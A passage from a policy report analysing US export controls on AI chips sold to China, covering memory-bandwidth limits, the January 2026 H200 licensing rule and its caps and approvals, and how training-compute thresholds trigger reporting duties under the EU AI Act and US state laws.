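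IFP counted more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, on order for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies. Together these chips would have a 16-bit peak of 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the same as Colossus had in March 2025, but it would take more than six times as many chips to reach it.

In April 2025, the Trump administration required a license for the H20 as well. It left the 2023 thresholds unchanged, so a chip below all of them now needed permission. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). In July, Huang announced that US officials had assured NVIDIA it would get licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip," which suggests the reversal had more to do with trade talks than with a new view of memory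 bandwidth.

Beijing then blocked purchases of the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. In December 2025, Trump approved the more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. Its memory bandwidth is only 20 percent higher, so the maximum speed for a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model would rise from 57 to 69 tokens per second. The approval made a much bigger difference to training than to this kind of inference.

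The H20 is now legal to sell to China under license, but NVIDIA isn't shipping it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that US policy allows sales of both the H20 and the H200 to vetted Chinese companies, with a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips. On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping China licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes both chips. She gave no reason. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products there in the previous quarter, but it didn't break the figure down by chip, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

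### Controls on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted memory as a component in December 2024, when its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs lists these under code 3A090.c. The controls matter most to Chinese companies such as Huawei that design their own AI chips and need HBM beside the processor. HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

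The rule took effect on December 2, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, but buyers seem to have expected it. AI Frontiers cites reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before. If these were complete stacks, they would be enough for 1.4 million processors that use five each, as the H100 does.

The control covers memory that a company buys separately. The H20 comes with 96 gigabytes of HBM already in the package, and NVIDIA could still sell it to China without a license until April 2025.

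In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to use a memory measure for finished chips in its licensing policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the ordinary working memory of computers. It includes HBM, which is stacked DRAM, and the GDDR memory on gaming cards. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which data can pass between the chip and all of its DRAM, inside the package or outside it.

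If a chip reaches some of its DRAM over a link to other devices, the exporter can leave that traffic out of total DRAM bandwidth, provided it counts toward "interconnect bandwidth." This second measure adds up the transfer rates in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except connections to other chips in the same package. An exporter therefore can't omit memory traffic from both figures. Applicants have to report interconnect bandwidth, and an independent lab has to confirm it, but only total DRAM bandwidth has a limit.

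A designer could use this by moving memory out of the package and into a shared pool. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists such pools among the industry's current responses to the bandwidth shortage. For now, links are too slow to replace HBM. Rubin's NVLink carries 3 terabytes per second, compared with 19.2 for its HBM.

A chip must be below both limits to get the more favorable review, whereas cutting one figure was enough under the 2022 test. Among NVIDIA's GPUs, though, the bandwidth limit doesn't exclude any chip that the TPP limit would have let through. The H200, with 4,800 gigabytes per second, is below both limits, and Blackwell, with 8,000, already exceeds the TPP limit.

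A bigger weakness is that the bandwidth limit is part of the review policy, so it applies only to chips that already need a license. A chip with the H20's processing power and Rubin's memory would still be below the 2023 thresholds, but with the 70-billion-parameter model it could generate up to 274 tokens per second for one user, almost six times the H100's maximum. To stop its export, the US government would have to make a separate decision, as it did for the H20.

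### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

The definition also leaves out static random-access memory, or SRAM, which designers build into the processor. SRAM is much faster than DRAM but takes up far more space per bit. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) explains that two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, filled very large chips with SRAM to avoid the problems of DRAM and HBM. NVIDIA took over Groq's technology in December 2025. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) calls the deal the largest in NVIDIA's history. The first product, the Groq 3 LPU, was in full production by August 2026.

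Each Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. This is 23 times the limit for total DRAM bandwidth, but SRAM bandwidth doesn't count toward that limit. The chip can also reach some DRAM through other parts of the server, but NVIDIA designed it to work mainly from SRAM.

Its drawback is capacity. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 of these chips, and a full rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes, less than a single H200. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that even a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 chips. If the 140 chips take turns, each handling its own layers of the larger model, they read its 70 gigabytes at 150 terabytes per second. That allows about 2,140 tokens per second for one user, compared with a limit of 48 on the H100, though delays on the links between chips would lower the 2,140 figure. NVIDIA cites a benchmark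 of about 3,400 tokens per second for a rack, which the article describes as a test with one request at a time.

The Groq 3 isn't caught by the bandwidth measure, but it is caught by TPP. NVIDIA gives 9.6 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits for a tray of eight chips, so each chip has a TPP of about 9,600, twice the main threshold, and needs a license for export to China. The chip is below both limits in the January 2026 policy, but the rule's summary restricts that policy to chips already on sale in the United States at the time.

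NVIDIA has denied reports that it plans to sell the chip in China. In March 2026, Reuters reported that the company was preparing Groq chips for China that were not downgraded, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*. Huang called the report "totally false," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). NVIDIA also denied an August report that the chips would reach China by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's August article suggests that the chip complies with the export rules, but this is hard to reconcile with its TPP of 9,600.

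A version below the thresholds is technically possible because decode needs little arithmetic. At two operations per byte, reading 150 terabytes per second requires only 300 trillion operations per second, a TPP of 2,400. If NVIDIA removed slightly more than three quarters of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and the die were large enough to keep the density below 3.2, the chip would need no license under 3A090 and would lose almost no speed for a single user. NVIDIA has not announced such a chip.

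BIS could extend the bandwidth measure to SRAM, but nearly every modern processor has some SRAM as a cache, a small store for data it uses often. The H20 has 60 megabytes in just one of its caches. A rule would need a minimum capacity to avoid covering ordinary processors, and designers could then keep their chips just below it.

### Inference chips with cheaper memory

Other designers are trying memory that is slower than HBM but cheaper and easier to get. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that uses GDDR7 instead of HBM. Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic, so TPP is a good measure of such a chip. The definition of total DRAM bandwidth also explicitly includes GDDR. By March 2026, NVIDIA had apparently dropped the CPX in favor of the Groq 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026). Huawei also makes separate chips for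 prefill and decode.

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* argues for a decode chip with less arithmetic, more memory and deliberately lower bandwidth, aimed at customers smaller than the big cloud companies. NVIDIA's RTX Spark, a platform for laptops and small desktops, illustrates this trade-off. Its 128 gigabytes of memory can hold the 70-billion-parameter model, but its bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second limits it to about four tokens per second. A dedicated chip of this kind could fall below every current threshold and would suit work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight.

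### Racks that work as one machine

TPP and total DRAM bandwidth describe a single chip, but operators of large models use many chips together. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of decode, models the hardware by its arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delays when chips synchronize. If several chips share a model, each reads only its own part, so the speed that memory bandwidth allows rises with the number of chips until delays on the links become the limit. Eight linked H20s have a combined TPP only about 20 percent higher than that of one H100. Their combined bandwidth is 32 terabytes per second, which would allow up to 457 tokens per second for one user if the links caused no delay.

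NVIDIA's two current racks differ even more from each other. The figures for the first rack are totals for all its GPUs, and its TPP is based on the number format that gives the highest value.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 GPUs | 256 LPUs |
| Combined TPP | 10.1 million | 2.5 million |
| Main memory for the model | 20.7 TB of HBM | 128 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,380 TB/s | 40,000 TB/s |
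| Link bandwidth | 216 TB/s | 640 TB/s |

The Groq rack has a quarter of the Rubin rack's TPP, but its memory is 29 times as fast. NVIDIA says its compiler, the software that schedules the work, can make hundreds of LPUs operate as a single system.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum for all the chips in a data center or in several linked ones, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the sum does not include memory, and the rule leaves out the HBM entry, 3A090.c. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold with about 750 H100s or H200s, so the two chips count the same even though the H200 has larger and faster memory.

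NVIDIA sells the Groq rack to work with GPUs rather than replace them. In NVIDIA's design, Rubin GPUs handle prefill and the parts of decode that need a lot of memory, and the LPUs handle the rest of decode. Since Rubin is barred from China, a Chinese buyer couldn't assemble the system as NVIDIA intends. But one of Reuters's sources said the version for China could work with other systems.

### Training as the target

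BIS aimed its 2023 thresholds at chips for training, and there is a good case for targeting training rather than inference. Training, like prefill, processes large amounts of text at once and depends heavily on arithmetic, so TPP is a reasonable measure. A company has to train an advanced model of its own before it can run one, and inference is harder to prevent because Chinese companies such as Baidu already make inference chips. If the aim was to slow training, the rule looks successful in the case of the H20, since matching the TPP of one H100 takes almost seven H20s.

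But customers can buy seven H20s, and according to IFP, Tencent has put H20s into a data center that was used to train a large model. IFP considers this a probable violation of a separate control on chips for supercomputers. Memory also affects training. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, treats both limits in the January policy as stand-ins for training ability, because higher memory bandwidth helps developers train larger models and use chips more efficiently.

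Reinforcement learning further weakens the distinction. In this form of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The model generates its attempts token by token, so part of the training run is decode. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generate many more tokens per query. Their attempts during training are long for the same reason. A Chinese developer could generate these attempts on H20s and reserve its scarce H100s for adjusting the parameters.

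The H20 is still not as good as an H100 for reinforcement learning. No user is waiting for the attempts, so a developer can run hundreds at once, and the H100's faster arithmetic is an advantage in large batches. But long attempts have large caches, which keep the batches smaller and favor chips with more memory. The more of its training a developer does through reinforcement learning, the more useful a chip with low TPP and fast memory becomes, so these chips matter even if the controls are meant only to slow down training.

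## Rules written around a named chip generation

BIS built the case-by-case review that it opened for China in January 2026 around two existing products, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

The rule only changes how the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews a license application. To avoid a presumption of denial, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, mistakenly puts "or" between the two limits, which would exempt a chip with any amount of processing power from that presumption as long as its memory was slow.

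AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is only 0.4 percent below the processing limit, while the competing H200 is about 25 percent below it. If BIS had set the limit just above the H200, it would have excluded the MI325X. The older H100 also qualifies.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips shipped to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, still face a presumption of denial, and so do chips for Chinese-owned data centers in third countries. NVIDIA therefore has to bring its chips to the United States first, which lets the government collect a share of the sale. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that President Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and MI325X the day after BIS issued the rule. The US Constitution restricts taxes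 on exports, and an import tariff has much the same effect. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise $6.75 billion at most and thinks it may not survive a legal challenge.

The exporter also has to meet several conditions in its application:

- It must show that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- It must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced kind for American users.
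- It must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use.
- It must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, the checks by which the buyer finds out who will use the chips, and of its physical security.
- It must list any customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, that will use the chips by remote access. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that it won't pass on model weights, the parameters of a trained model, to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
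- It must have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell an improved chip under an old name. If an application lacks the certifications, BIS reviews it under a presumption of denial.

### Which parts are fixed and which move

The two performance limits are absolute numbers that stay in force until BIS amends them. The restriction to chips already on sale in the United States is less certain, because BIS included it only in the rule's summary and not in the amended regulation, which is the text that binds exporters.

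The difference matters for new products. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU is below both limits but reached full production only in August 2026. If the summary applies, the chip came too late for case-by-case review. If only the regulation applies, NVIDIA could seek a license as soon as it had American sales to count toward the volume cap. A designer could also release a chip with a TPP of 20,900 that uses less power or costs less than the MI325X, and it would qualify on the same terms. BIS could still refuse the license, since case-by-case review leaves the decision to officials.

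The volume cap can rise without an amendment. BIS compares the aggregate TPP of a product that a company has exported to China and Macau with the aggregate TPP of the same product that it has shipped for use in the United States, from launch to the date of the application. Every unit has the same TPP, so the company can export half as many chips as it has shipped for American use. The cap never falls, because BIS counts all American shipments since launch, including chips that have since worn out. But it rises only while American customers keep buying the product, and most stop once a better one is available. According to IFP, combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

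The supply conditions depend on the market at the time of the sale. An application that fails during a shortage of memory or foundry capacity could succeed a year later for the same chip and buyer.

### How many chips the cap allows

NVIDIA doesn't publish sales by model, so outsiders have to estimate the cap. CNAS starts with Epoch AI's estimate that NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. It assumes that two million of these were H200s, because NVIDIA only began delivering that model in 2024, and that 85 percent of the H200s went to customers in the United States, based on the American share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity outside China. That makes 1.7 million H200s in the United States and a cap of 850,000 for China. Other analysts use the same method with slightly different assumptions.

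| | H200s sold | Share in the United States | Cap for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 |
| IFP | 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 |
| McGuire | 2 million in the United States alone | – | 1 million |

Including the MI325X brings CNAS's estimate to the equivalent of 890,000 H200s. CNAS estimates the total could reach 2.3 million if BIS also licensed the H100 and every other chip that meets the limits. It considers this unlikely because the tariff applies only to the H200 and MI325X, which suggests the administration means to approve only those two.

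The estimates differ more on how much the cap will grow. IAPS expected it to rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off. That growth would require American customers to buy another 300,000 chips every quarter, but worldwide Hopper sales had already fallen to less than a tenth of that. CNAS assumed that the cap would barely grow, which fits the sales figures much better.

At 16-bit precision, 850,000 H200s have a combined peak of about 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, four times that of Colossus in March 2025. CNAS says this is enough to train models that match or exceed the leading American models of early 2026. It estimates that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s domestically in 2026, an average of two forecasts that differ widely. By that estimate, the permitted imports would be more than twice domestic production. IFP assumes lower Chinese output and estimates that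 a million imported chips would be about four times domestic production.

### The permitted chips and the frontier

When BIS published the rule, NVIDIA's most advanced chip on the market was Blackwell Ultra. Less than seven months later, the company began production shipments of Rubin. The table compares both chips with the H200 and shows their advantage over it in parentheses.

| | H200 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
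|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 60,000 (3.8 times) | 140,000 (8.8 times) |
| 16-bit petaFLOP/s | 0.99 | 2.5 (2.5 times) | 4 (4 times) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s (1.7 times) | 19.2 TB/s (4 times) |
| Memory | 141 GB | 288 GB (2 times) | 288 GB (2 times) |

The limit of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP) was 35 percent of the figure for NVIDIA's best chip in January and 15 percent in August. IFP placed the H200 one generation behind the frontier in March 2026. By November, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* described it as two generations behind.

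A fixed limit on what China may buy becomes stricter relative to the frontier as the hardware improves. In 16-bit performance, 850,000 H200s equal about 210,000 Rubins, roughly the number NVIDIA now ships in three months. CNAS, which opposes the sales, concedes that the American lead will widen if American compute keeps tripling every year while exports stay fixed. It thinks this would reduce the harm to national security but not eliminate it. A developer can still train the same model on the permitted chips as in January.

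McGuire is more worried about what happens when officials apply the same logic to newer chips. He calculates that if BIS let China buy half as many NVIDIA GB300s (Blackwell Ultra) as American customers had bought, China could get 2.5 million of them in 2027. That would increase the compute China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent over what its own chips could provide. NVIDIA asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times, but the administration has not agreed.

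### Whether the exports cost American customers chips

BIS made licenses conditional on American supply but gave no method for judging it. IFP proposed a method that treats existing stock and new production separately.

In late 2025, NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock and few buyers for them. IFP found only weak evidence that selling these chips to China would deprive American customers. NVIDIA reportedly offered them to Chinese companies at $27,000 each, while American online prices were between $30,000 and $34,000. By IFP's definition, a sale diverts supply if even one American customer would have bought the chips at the Chinese price. BIS would need private information about orders and discounts to determine whether such a customer existed.

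New production is different, because the H200 needs the same scarce parts as better chips. Each H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and NVIDIA's B200 uses eight of the same type. If memory makers can't increase their output, making 100,000 H200s takes 600,000 stacks that could have gone into 75,000 B200s. The B200 has more than twice the H200's TPP, so American customers would have to wait for 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. IFP presents this as the maximum effect. It is a delay, since the B200s could still be made once more memory became available.

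The assumption about memory was realistic in early 2026, because all three major suppliers had sold out their production for the year. NVIDIA still made about 250,000 new H200s between January and early March, which by the same calculation could have delayed up to 187,500 B200s. It then stopped making them while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and reportedly used the capacity for Rubin. In mid-March, Huang said H200 production would start again.

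McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent" partly because of this condition. He argues that officials will have to block most or all exports if they apply it faithfully, and that it will protect nothing if they apply it loosely. IFP's findings support him on new production but leave more room for sales from existing stock. The 700,000 chips that NVIDIA already had would have filled most of the cap.

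### What BIS can check

IAPS reviewed each condition and concluded that the terms are strict but enforcement is weak. BIS can't check whether a sale diverts foundry capacity without seeing the foundry's order book. The foundry has no reason to report how it divides its capacity, though American companies have reason to complain if their orders are late. McGuire adds that officials would find it very hard to prove that an exporter knowingly made a false certification.

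After delivery, BIS depends on the buyer to follow the rules. IAPS points out that the H200 has no remote off switch, and it doubts that threatening to refuse future licenses would work on a company that already had hundreds of thousands of chips. Remote access is even harder to monitor. IAPS also cites a description of BIS enforcement as relying on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel."

The know-your-customer (KYC) condition relies on companies such as Alibaba to refuse customers connected to the Chinese military. CNAS considers this unrealistic because Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. It also cites Huawei, which probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.

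The laboratory tests are easier to enforce because they take place in the United States before the chips leave. The volume cap also depends on records that the exporter keeps and BIS can demand. These conditions can show what kind of chips went to China and how many, but not who uses them there.

### What BIS approved

Licensing data are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the applications for H200s and MI325Xs, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications by May 11, while the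 companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. The approved total is close to the cap that CNAS estimated for the two products combined.

BIS approved very different shares of what the buyers requested. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. These four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total, and all are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. McGuire called that share "astonishing," according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. However, Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the licenses. The Pentagon had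 added the other three in February but soon withdrew that list, and it named them again in June. The January rule also has its own definition of a military user and doesn't refer to the Pentagon's list.

The approvals for AMD are hard to reconcile with the volume cap. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi were each approved to buy about 75,000 AMD chips. The total is about 225,000, but IFP had estimated the cap for the MI325X at 29,600. For the cap to allow that many, AMD would have needed 450,000 American sales, and Epoch AI estimated its worldwide sales at 79,200. The published figures don't show whether that estimate is much too low or BIS approved more than its own rule allows, intending to check the cap before shipment.

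There are also questions about how carefully officials examined the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. NVIDIA says that the process took more than half a year and that BIS attached strict conditions.

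### What reached China

The approvals led to few deliveries at first, largely because Beijing resisted them. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s couldn't enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. By May, about ten companies had American permission, but none had received any chips, according to Outlook India.

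On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler's statement covered mainland China and Hong Kong. BIS had already approved nearly 880,000 chips by then.

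In August, Beijing began to admit some H200s under its own case-by-case import licenses. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). This conflicts with the BIS rule, which favors users in China and maintains the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centers elsewhere. Placing the chips in Hong Kong can satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but BIS's China policy covers it.

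By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA's accounts suggest much smaller sales. The company's $2.4 billion of Hopper revenue from China in the quarter to October 25 equals about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, while 600,000 would cost more than $16 billion. NVIDIA may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

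NVIDIA then stopped its licensed Hopper shipments to China, including those that BIS had already approved. If the 600,000 chips exist, they include some that neither country is using. Any that NVIDIA made in 2026 also used memory that could have gone into B200s.

### The case for selling

Kessler defended the rule in January by saying that export controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, as Financial Express reported. Huang had argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, similarly argued that the American ban was giving Beijing what it wanted, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse. ITIF also argued that the sales would not squander America's main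 advantage in AI, because the H200 was no longer NVIDIA's best chip.

Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports the first part of this argument. It restricted a chip that Chinese companies had ordered in large numbers, as a government would if it cared more about its domestic industry than about immediate access to compute. But this also weakens the conclusion, because if Beijing decides how many American chips come in, Washington can't keep Chinese companies dependent on them simply by allowing sales. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes the choice of the H200 over Blackwell as an attempt at compromise, and stresses that China is working to end its dependence on Western technology in any case.

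The commercial benefit has been small so far. Licensed sales to China made up about 2.2 percent of NVIDIA's data-center revenue in the October quarter, according to Business Today, and less than 1 percent in the quarter before. The predicted increase in China's compute hasn't happened either, because most of the chips haven't been delivered. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if China received the full 850,000.

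After Mast released the data, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that no further restrictions on older NVIDIA chips were necessary. Many in Congress disagree. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress of any sale to adversaries of chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). The bill would lower the threshold by about 85 percent in TPP, from the H200 to the H20, but it too would be based on a chip that NVIDIA designed in 2023.

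## Training compute as the trigger for reporting

Export controls are based on how fast a chip can work, while the reporting laws for AI models are based on how much computation went into training a model. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has traveled and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Anyone can look up a chip's speed on its data sheet, but training compute depends on how many chips a developer used, for how long and how efficiently.

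### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model performs two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

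Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the European Union's threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares this with a detailed calculation that includes the extra work for long texts. That calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the formula's estimate is only about 6 percent too low.

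Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reached, usually 20 to 60 percent for language models. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would need 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. Among 23 models whose developers disclosed enough for both methods, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

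Neither method accounts for the number format. Under total processing performance (TPP), an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, but in training compute they count the same. Erben and colleagues defend this on the grounds that two models trained with the same number of operations have nearly the same capabilities, even if one developer used shorter numbers. A developer who switches to a shorter format therefore reaches the threshold sooner, with no change to the rule. The next table shows how many chips running at 40 percent of their peak it takes to reach the two thresholds in current laws within 100 days.

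| Chip and format | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 9,300 | 93,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 720 | 7,200 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 165 | 1,650 |

In 2020, only a giant cluster could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. With 16-bit numbers, it now takes 100 racks of Rubin chips, about a tenth of what NVIDIA ships in a month.

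### What the laws require

Four measures have used training compute as a trigger, and one of them is no longer in force.

| Measure | Threshold in operations | Status | Main reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | duties apply since August 2, 2025 | notify the European Commission of the model; report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | revoked January 20, 2025 | report planned training, security measures and safety-test results |
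| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | in force since January 1, 2026 | publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | in force from January 1, 2027 | publish safety plans; report safety incidents |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable models and therefore poses "systemic risk." The developer must notify the Commission, with evidence, within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must still document their training compute,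 training time and energy use, and show the records to the authorities on request.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was meant for future models. It required companies to tell the government about planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the model weights, and what they found in red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model behave dangerously). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that nobody had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ operations by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

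California first tried to set a threshold with a stricter bill, SB 1047. A model had to meet two conditions, 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. The bill also covered large models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is mostly about transparency. It counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

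The American state laws use a threshold ten times as high as Europe's, so a model like Llama 3.1 falls under the European rules for systemic risk but under neither state law. The laws also differ in when they apply to a model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that European oversight of a model depends on its release on the EU market. A company could therefore use a much more capable model internally without anyone outside the company knowing. California's summaries on internal use fill part of this gap, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

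### Why the total is a weaker guide to capability

Legislators chose training compute because it was once a fairly good predictor of a language model's capability. Scaling laws, which researchers derived from many training runs, describe how a model's errors in predicting text decrease as its developer adds compute. These laws cover pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token. In an essay written with policy specialists at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act.

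Better algorithms have weakened the connection between compute and capability from the beginning, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, developers used to need a model with about 34 billion parameters to get 80 percent of the answers right. Erben and colleagues cite later work in which specialized training, using about 2 percent of the model's original compute, raised the score of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent. But that was a narrow test, and such small models don't reason as flexibly across subjects as large ones. DeepSeek's V3 is a broader example. The Chinese company trained it on 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. They were H800s, which NVIDIA had designed to get around the first export rule.

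Regulators could correct for better algorithms by changing the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI sees a bigger problem in the new ways developers spend compute, since some add far more capability per operation than others.

The clearest evidence comes from reasoning training, which turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was an early result. Epoch AI compared o1 at its high setting with GPT-4o, which it believes was the underlying model:

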